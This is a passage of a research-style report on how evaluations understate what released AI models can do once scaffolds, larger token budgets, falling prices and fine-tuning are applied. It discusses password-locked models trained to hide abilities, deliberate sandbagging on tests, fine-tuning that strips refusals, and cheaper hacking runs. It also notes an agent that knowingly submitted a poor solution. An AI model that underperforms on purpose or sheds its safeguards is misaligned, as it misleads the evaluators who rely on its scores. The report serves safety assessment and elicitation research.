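The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
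| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning on each turn hardly mattered, presumably because the model did not have to reconstruct its earlier conclusions. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard scaffold.

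ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so this was not a gain after release. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold for both models, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large gain that came from new weights.

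ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so differences in score reflect the models. It also holds that a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to remember. Both are good reasons when comparing models. But a safety assessor wants to know the most a user could get out of the model, and the standard scaffold's 62.7% would have been badly misleading about that. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

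### Software repair and the cost of a right answer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar gap in programming. The best scaffolds from outside developers reliably beat a basic ReAct agent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The difference was largest in late 2024, when scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

The institute does not specify whether this means 40 percentage points or a 40% rise relative to the basic agent. A relative rise seems more likely. As noted above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scored 33% with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong. If the best agents scored near 62%, a gap of 40 points would put the basic agent at about 22%, well below even the weakly elicited score. A relative rise of 40% would put it at about 44%. The scaffolds would then have added about 18 points, which is a large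 gain but less than half of 40 points.

The institute also compared generations of models and found that, historically, a new model in the basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. Someone with an older model and a good scaffold could therefore stay ahead of someone using the newest model in the basic scaffold. More recent tests showed this gap narrowing. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the latest models.

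Scaffolds affect cost as well as accuracy. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both measures on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in AI models typically cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so the largest saving from changing the scaffold equalled roughly two years of model progress.

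A hundredfold saving matters for safety even if the highest score stays the same. If the price of attempting an attack falls from $50,000 to $500, many people could afford it instead of only a few well-funded groups. A model's record of safe use may therefore partly reflect high prices, which can fall without any change in the weights. Scaffolds can also spread quickly. Gundlach and colleagues mention that the scaffold behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked by accident in March 2026.

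The hundredfold figure is the top of a wide range. The ratios are measured against a general-purpose scaffold that makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and a different baseline would change them. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their own benchmarks to be much use elsewhere. All of the scaffolds come from one set of results, which has too little data over time to show how fast they are improving.

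Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for price and differences between benchmarks. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching to a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Model rankings therefore changed considerably on most benchmarks. A larger evaluation by Ndzomga, which *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites, covered 33 scaffolds and found that model rankings were stable even though scores changed. The disagreement about rankings is unresolved, but both studies imply that a model's score with one scaffold is a poor guide to its score with another.

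### Where a better scaffold added little

In February 2026, METR tested whether scaffolds sold by AI companies would change its measurements of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. Many programmers assume that the companies' scaffolds are far better than the plain ones testers use, and METR had heard this as an objection to its measurements. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe.

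To allow for chance, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and earlier trials with other models had shown no major improvement either.

The commercial scaffolds also caused problems. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. Companies design these products for people who check in on the work, so the scaffolds may not help an agent on METR's tasks, which run without anyone watching.

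METR considered whether its comparison had been unfair, but giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary result. A special version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better, and METR expected that small changes to Claude Code and Codex could improve them moderately. The test cannot show how far all four scaffolds fall short of the best possible one, but it makes a large, easy gain on this kind of task unlikely for these two models.

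*Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post by micjm (2026), reached a similar conclusion for newer models. It used data from the finance software company Ramp, which had tested 13 models on software tasks, both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a command line. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the post singled out, lost only 0.4 points in the generic scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra lost the most, 9.8 points each.

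The pattern across all 13 models is suggestive but weak. If a model's strength made no difference, a trend this marked would appear by chance about one time in 20, and strength accounted for only about 30% of the variation in losses. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra had almost the same score on the index of general ability that micjm used, yet one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. It is safer to conclude that the strongest models lost little on these tasks than that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve.

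Scaffolds may also affect a model's behavior less than its capabilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations on six leading models, in which the choice of scaffold made little difference to safety benchmark scores when the question format stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring about a model's willingness to cause harm, but it does not show how much harm a malicious user could do with a better scaffold.

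### Scaffolds that models write for themselves

Building a good scaffold has so far taken skilled people, which slows later gains. If a released model could improve its own scaffold, anyone with enough money for computing could look for gains without that skill. Lehmann and Vahdati tested how close models had come to improving their own scaffolds by autumn 2026.

Researchers gave each model a nearly empty code repository and asked it to build a scaffold for playing ARC-AGI-3. The scaffold then played five development games. The model received the scores, the costs and a full record of play, and could rewrite anything before a second round. No human edited the code. The researchers ran 27 of these projects and tested every version on 20 other games, whose results the models never saw.

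Two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five development games. On the 20 other games, the average gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.44 to 7.35. This interval includes zero, so the revisions may not have improved the average score on those games. Part of the gain on the development games was probably specific to the games the models had studied.

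Scores in individual projects rose or fell sharply. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol improved how its scaffold handled memory and allocated moves, and its score on the unseen games rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, the same model at a higher effort setting cut costs by keeping less of the earlier conversation, and its score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

The models were better at producing new versions than at judging them. They could have kept the old scaffold, but all 54 revisions changed it. When the researchers instead picked whichever version had done best on the development games, the average gain on the unseen games rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule is easy to automate, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another system, RRSI, whose improvements did carry over to new tasks after 20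 to 40 rounds with explicit rules for rejecting bad changes.

For some models, scaffolds designed by people still worked far better than those the models built themselves. Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.95 on the unseen games with the scaffolds it had built and revised, but scored 100 on every public game with Tycho. Some of that difference may reflect how Tycho's developers chose their final design. The gap was much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with scaffolds it built for itself and 99.9 on the official test with the simple provider adapter that preserves its reasoning. The study covered only two rounds of revision on one benchmark, so it is better evidence that self-improvement was unreliable in 2026 than that it will remain so.

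### Which tasks and models gain most

What the weaker scaffold lacked explains much of the difference between the large and small gains. The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. OpenAI's improved version still could not run code, an ability that Tycho added. In the comparisons by METR and Ramp, both scaffolds could run commands and see the results, and the differences were below 10 points or too small to detect. METR's March 2024 experiment, which found an uncertain gain of eight points, fits the same pattern.

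Scaffolds can raise GAIA scores through how they organise the work, not only by supplying something that was missing. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that has a planner, an actor and a rater. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap between the model's best and worst scaffolds shrinks from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so some of the gain may come from the tools. But the two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 75% with one and 86% with the other.

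Scaffolds help most on long tasks in which the model must discover something early and use it later, and can see from the environment whether a step has worked. Games, software repair, optimisation and many of the tasks that security agents attempt have these features. Scaffolds help less with questions that a model can answer in one reply, and even step-by-step prompting produced no clear gain on questions of everyday knowledge.

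It is less clear which models gain most from scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* predicted before its experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. With faulty runs excluded, this held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds. GPT-5.5 hardly depended on its scaffold at either level, with gaps of 4 and 6 points. Every model ran with reasoning switched off, so a scaffold that forced Opus to plan may have supplied what its own reasoning would normally provide.

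A model can be too weak to benefit from a scaffold. The scaffold can remind it of a rule, but the model still has to work out the rule itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Anthropic models, scored 22.6% on the easier GAIA questions when it had to write a full plan first, which was about half its best score. Lehmann and Vahdati tested scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol on two smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, and found that their scores did not improve.

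At the other extreme, a task may be too easy for the scaffold to show any effect. In a later version of the Tycho study, Lehmann and colleagues ran four newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with four ways of organising the work. Every combination averaged at least 98.68% on the public games, even when the model wrote no simulation. However, all four methods kept a full record of play, and GPT-6 Astra had lost more than 35 points without its earlier reasoning. The newest models may no longer need elaborate scaffolds for these games, but the results don't show that they could do without memory.

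Models that can manage each step of a task but lose track over the whole of it therefore have the most to gain. As models improve, they lose track only on longer and harder tasks, so the gap may move to those tasks rather than close. Most of the small gains also come from programming, where developers have trained their models intensively and testers know which tools to provide. A test of a rarer and more dangerous skill may have had neither advantage, so its result could be as far below what the model can do as GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 was.

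## Letting a model work for longer

A user can also get more out of a released model by letting it work for longer. Most agents run under a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write on one task before the scaffold stops it. If the limit is too low, the model fails tasks it could have finished.

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a locally run model called Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks when it was limited to writing 115,000 tokens per run. It used up this budget before it began to write a solution. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62 runs. In a small check, success also rose when the instructions still stated the old limit, so the improvement came from the extra tokens and not from telling the model about them.

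Token budgets for agents are often much larger than this, partly because many also include the tokens the model reads, such as the earlier turns that the scaffold resends each time. A run of 50 million tokens counted this way contains far less than 50 million tokens of new writing.

### The cumulative success curve

Testers can find out how a score depends on the token budget by running a model with a very large budget and recording when each attempt succeeds. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. One succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 4 million and one after 12 million, while the other two never succeed. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, only the first attempt would have succeeded, so the score would be 20%. With 5 million it would be 40%, and with 50 million 60%.

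The cumulative success curve shows this share for every budget. If κᵢ is the number of tokens after which attempt i first succeeds, and N is the number of attempts, then the value of the curve at budget t is

S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

Testers usually plot the token budget on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model could reach with more tokens. If the score has levelled off, more tokens alone are unlikely to help much, though a different scaffold might.

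A larger budget helps by letting a long attempt finish, but longer work is not better in itself. *Concise-9B* (2026), a study of a small reasoning model, found that accuracy rose with the budget even though the longest pieces of reasoning were correct least often, partly because hard problems take more reasoning.

### One long attempt or many short ones

The same number of tokens can be used for one long attempt or several short ones. In the example above, two of the five attempts succeeded within 10 million tokens. If the model's true chance of success within 10 million tokens is 40%, five independent attempts of that length have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of at least one success. A single attempt with all 50 million tokens has a 60% chance. But a hundred attempts of 500,000 tokens would probably all fail, because no attempt in the example succeeded that early.

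Repeated short attempts help only if each is long enough to reach an answer and a person or program can recognise the right one. The attempts may also not be independent, since a model may make the same mistake about a problem every time.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared working longer in one session with making independent attempts. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and measured performance in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating one further attempt, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several systems improved faster than this at first when they kept working in one session. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than this, and new attempts would have been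 a better use of the tokens.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The broadest controlled evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold, which summarised earlier turns when the conversation grew too long.

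Each model made ten attempts at every task, half of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate model ended the attempt if the answers kept repeating. The researchers added results from two earlier sets of hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five. In the capture-the-flag tasks, a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

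| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain beyond the typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
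| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 2.5–50 million | 50 million | Not reported |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 10–100 million | 100 million | Not reported |

The two large averages are uncertain. The paper gives them as 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points, so the gain probably varied widely between models. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so each task was worth more than eight points.

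On some tasks, even the largest token budgets tested were too small to show the models' full capability. Every model levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. But on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag hacking tasks, every model was still improving at the largest budget, by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Scores on the hacking tasks had not levelled off even at 50 million tokens.

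A small gain in the table may be due to a high starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post that draws on the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where the table shows almost none. The blog post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table starts from the top of the published range, which is 7.3 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other. Most of the improvement came below those levels, so a tester who stopped at the low end of the published range would have missed it.

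The 25% is also probably a relative increase. The same blog post gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and cites Humanity's Last Exam with a limit of 5 million tokens. The 22% cannot mean percentage points, because the gain on that exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only about 12 points. On TerminalBench, where the average success rate ended near 66%, a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

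McFadyen and colleagues then divided each benchmark's largest budget among ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On HealthBench, where any answer above the median score counted as a success, it rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. The other three benchmarks gained only three to six points. HealthBench scores seem to stop improving when testers only lengthen each attempt, but the best of ten answers was often much better than a single one. Identifying that answer requires the grading scheme, which a patient would not have.

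### What feedback adds

In half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

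Scores with feedback overstate what a model can do unaided. If a model is told whether each answer is correct, it can keep guessing until it gets one right. A user asking a research question with no known answer cannot provide that feedback.

Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

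For some tasks, however, the feedback is realistic. A programmer can run tests, a proof checker can reject a bad step, and a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Both sets of hacking results in the study included feedback, so they may be closer than the exam scores to what a user could achieve. But failed attempts on a real network could alert its defenders.

### Why the longest tasks are cut off first

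Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Token use rose with human time following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, an eight-hour task would need about 4.3 to 8 million.

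A budget of 2.5 million tokens is more than enough for the one-hour task but cuts off every attempt at the eight-hour one. A model able to do both would seem unable to do long tasks, even though the budget caused the failure. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on that particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench and found only a modest link between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's result, because only three of the 500 tasks were rated above four hours, and a trend is harder to see over a narrow range.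 The study also measured how many tokens agents typically used, whereas AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest.

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it can compare them over time, and that this understates what they can do. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, its estimate of one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same measure rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

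The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a time horizon's doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the number of hours. The longest task in AISI's set is 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and most of the human times are experts' estimates. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt even with 2.5 million tokens, so the tests give little evidence of how it would do on longer ones.

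### Why newer models can hide more

Before late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of hacking tests because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

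McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on some of their benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed. They solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. There was little sign of this trend on the other three benchmarks in the comparison.

But newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, and they gained less from splitting the work into separate attempts. On short tasks, a low budget may therefore hide less of a new model's ability than it did of an old one's. In AISI's horizon figures, the increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours is sixfold and the increase from 2 hours to 14 is sevenfold, so the hidden share is similar, although the gap in working time is 3 hours 20 minutes in the first case and 12 hours in the second.

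The gap in hours matters more if a developer considers attacks beyond a certain length dangerous. If the developer tests each new model with the same token budget, both the old and new models may stay below that threshold, while the newer one would exceed it with more tokens. The test would then become less cautious even though it looks consistent.

### When the same work becomes cheaper

Anyone who can pay for a large token budget can use one on the day a model comes out. The extra performance becomes a gain after release if people did not try a large budget at first or could not afford one. Price is already a weak barrier for many hacking tasks. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

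Prices matter more for very long tasks and for large numbers of attempts. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a software program, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a run of 1 billion tokens would cost $1,200, and a thousand such runs would cost $1.2 million. As with cheaper scaffolds, a fall in price would let more groups afford these runs.

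The best-known figures for falling prices do not show that a fixed model gets cheaper to run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. The price at each date was that of the cheapest model that reached that level, so much of the fall could come from newer models rather than from GPT-4 itself.

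The same study followed the prices of individual models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models. Most closed models, whose weights only the developer and its partners hold, kept their launch price the whole time they were on sale. Closed models changed price in 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. The prices of popular open-weight models changed often and fell on average, because any company with suitable chips can offer the same model and undercut its rivals.

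OpenAI's o3 is an important exception among closed models. In June 2025, about two months after its release, OpenAI cut the price by 80%. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks model prices, recorded a fall from $10 to $2 per million tokens read and from $40 to $8 per million written, "for the very same model". An OpenAI employee credited engineers who made the model more efficient to run. These prices do not cover the o3 preview that drew attention in December 2024, because OpenAI later released a different version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute.

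Better software and newer chips can lower the cost of running fixed weights. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) repeatedly measured how fast different chips could run DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, software improvements doubled the output per chip at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. On the older H200, output in one standard set-up did not change over four months, because the software was already close to the chip's limit. Moving to new hardware made a larger difference. In the best case, NVIDIA's GB300 system performed 65 times as well as the H100 at the same numerical precision, though newer chips also cost more.

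Chip makers also report large savings. According to NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*, one hosting company's cost for a large open model fell from 20 to 10 cents per million tokens on newer chips, then to 5 cents with a less precise number format. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold*, reports that NVIDIA attributed a reduction of up to fivefold to about a month of software work. Both figures are best cases reported by NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Lower precision also rounds the model's weights, so the cheaper version is not quite the same model and may perform slightly differently.

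There is evidence that prices for some fixed models fell by a factor of a few within months, while prices for many others did not change. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. In its example, a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If the price fell fivefold, someone who could afford 2 million tokens could buy 10 million for the same amount. That is halfway from 2 million to 50 million on a logarithmic scale, so the success rate would rise to about 17.5%.

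The developer of a closed model controls the price of using it, but the price of using an open-weight model depends on chips, software and competitors that may not have existed when the developer released the weights.

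## Fine-tuning a released model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike better prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets. In its simplest form, somebody collects examples of a task with good answers, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model becomes more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, which needs no ready-made answers, the model attempts the task, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. With either method, the fine-tuned model usually keeps most of what the original had learned.

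### Who can fine-tune a model, and at what cost

A developer can fine-tune its own model at any time. Many developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples and then uses the adjusted model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the examples and withdraw the adjusted model, but the service still carries some risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open-weight one. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model without asking its developer, who has no way of finding out.

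The survey by Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, but the amount of money spent varies widely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear how much the need for suitable training data would hinder an attacker. At the upper end, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing.

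The largest open-weight models are harder to modify. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. However, developers are making the work easier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model with 816 billion weights that runs on high-end desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports that Meta released it with software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, so a desktop that can run Muse Spark Open may be unable to fine-tune it.

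### Three effects on a safety record

Suppose a translation agency fine-tunes a model for three jobs. The model refuses to translate witness statements from a murder trial because they describe violence. It already has the ability to translate them, and after some training it does. It also translates badly into Frisian, mixing in Dutch words, although its original training data contained plenty of Frisian. Training on a few dozen good translations makes it fluent. The last job involves a shorthand that a client invented last year. Nothing in the original training data resembles it, so the agency needs thousands of examples.

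Fine-tuning removed a refusal in the witness-statement job, drew out an existing ability in the Frisian job and taught a new one in the shorthand job. Only the Frisian job shows that the past record understated what the model could do. The model had the ability while people were testing and using it, but they took its poor translations for its limit. The agency already knew that the model could translate the witness statements but refused to. A record of failure on the shorthand would have been correct, because the ability was not in the weights before fine-tuning.

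All three effects matter for future safety. A model that has never helped with an attack because it refuses to may help once somebody removes the refusals. Tse and colleagues note that this can happen by accident, since ordinary training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. A newly taught ability can do as much damage as one the model had from the start, but it would not show up in the model's past record. In practice, the risk depends on how much data, money and skill the teaching would take.

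Poor testing can make a refusal look like an inability to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that Wallace and colleagues studied, scored zero on a set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them. A tester who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to test a version that does not refuse.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a model with a hidden ability can get the same scores as a model without it. The difference shows only in how each model responds to training.

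### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

Testers normally can't tell how much of a hidden ability they have recovered, because nobody knows the model's best possible performance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

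Researchers password-locked models of about 7 billion weights on coding, competition maths, multiple-choice exam questions and critiques of faulty code. Without the password, the models performed only as well as a weaker model. Fine-tuning on good answers restored most of the hidden performance with very few examples. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

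In coding, maths and multiple choice, the recovered scores came close to those with the password. Scores for code critiques stayed well below that level, probably because the models could not imitate the reference critiques closely. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers as examples, they recovered almost all of the performance on every task.

Training on examples from one subject often unlocked others. Training on one branch of maths restored performance in the others, and when a model was locked on both coding and maths, training on one helped with the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked had little effect.

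The method worked much less well with poor examples. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many examples they had. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. The difficulty grows as models improve, because people may not be able to write good examples of tasks that models do better than they do.

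A tester who has no good examples can still try reinforcement learning if there is a way to recognise a right answer. In one version, researchers had the locked model answer 640 problems per round and trained it on the 64 best answers, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and critiques. It worked less well in maths when the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever produced a correct solution, because there were almost no correct answers to reinforce. A locked model that produced random text did not recover at all.

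These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained the strong behaviour, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small experiment, toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the number was still small. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and further training easily recover abilities from earlier password-locked models. Opening a lock that weak shows little about how well the method works.

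Newer experiments therefore use stronger password locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds training that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. A simple technique that needed no examples or training still recovered part of the hidden ability. Researchers also use planted abilities to prepare for models that might deliberately hide an ability by doing badly on tests.

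These experiments show that fine-tuning is a much better check than prompting for whether a model has an ability, provided good examples exist. If a model still fails after training on good examples, it probably did not have the ability in an easily accessible form. Failure after training on weak examples is much weaker evidence of this.

### How little training is enough

If a model already has an ability, training should need to change very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the gap between a raw model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. In a model with 7 billion weights, 10,000 is about one in 700,000.

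That experiment measured the gain over a raw model, and a chat model has less left to gain. Training only a small number of weights also didn't reduce the compute in proportion, because the program still had to run the whole model on the examples to find good values for those weights.

Donoway and colleagues measure the information in the training examples instead. They calculate how improbable the model rates the right answer to each example just before training on it, and express this in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half counts as one bit, and one with a probability of a quarter counts as two. After training, they find the average number of bits per answer on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

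EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L is the final average on new examples.

Suppose two models start at 5 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after one example, so its EDL is 4 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 200 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first model probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it.

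A low EDL is evidence of a hidden ability only if performance has also improved. Training on random answers gives an EDL near zero because there is nothing useful to learn. A model may also absorb a few bits at the start just by learning the expected answer format.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and to tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Drawing out an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to produce a large share of a model's best performance. This agrees with the password experiments, where one good answer was often enough to unlock a model, but the models here had not been artificially locked.

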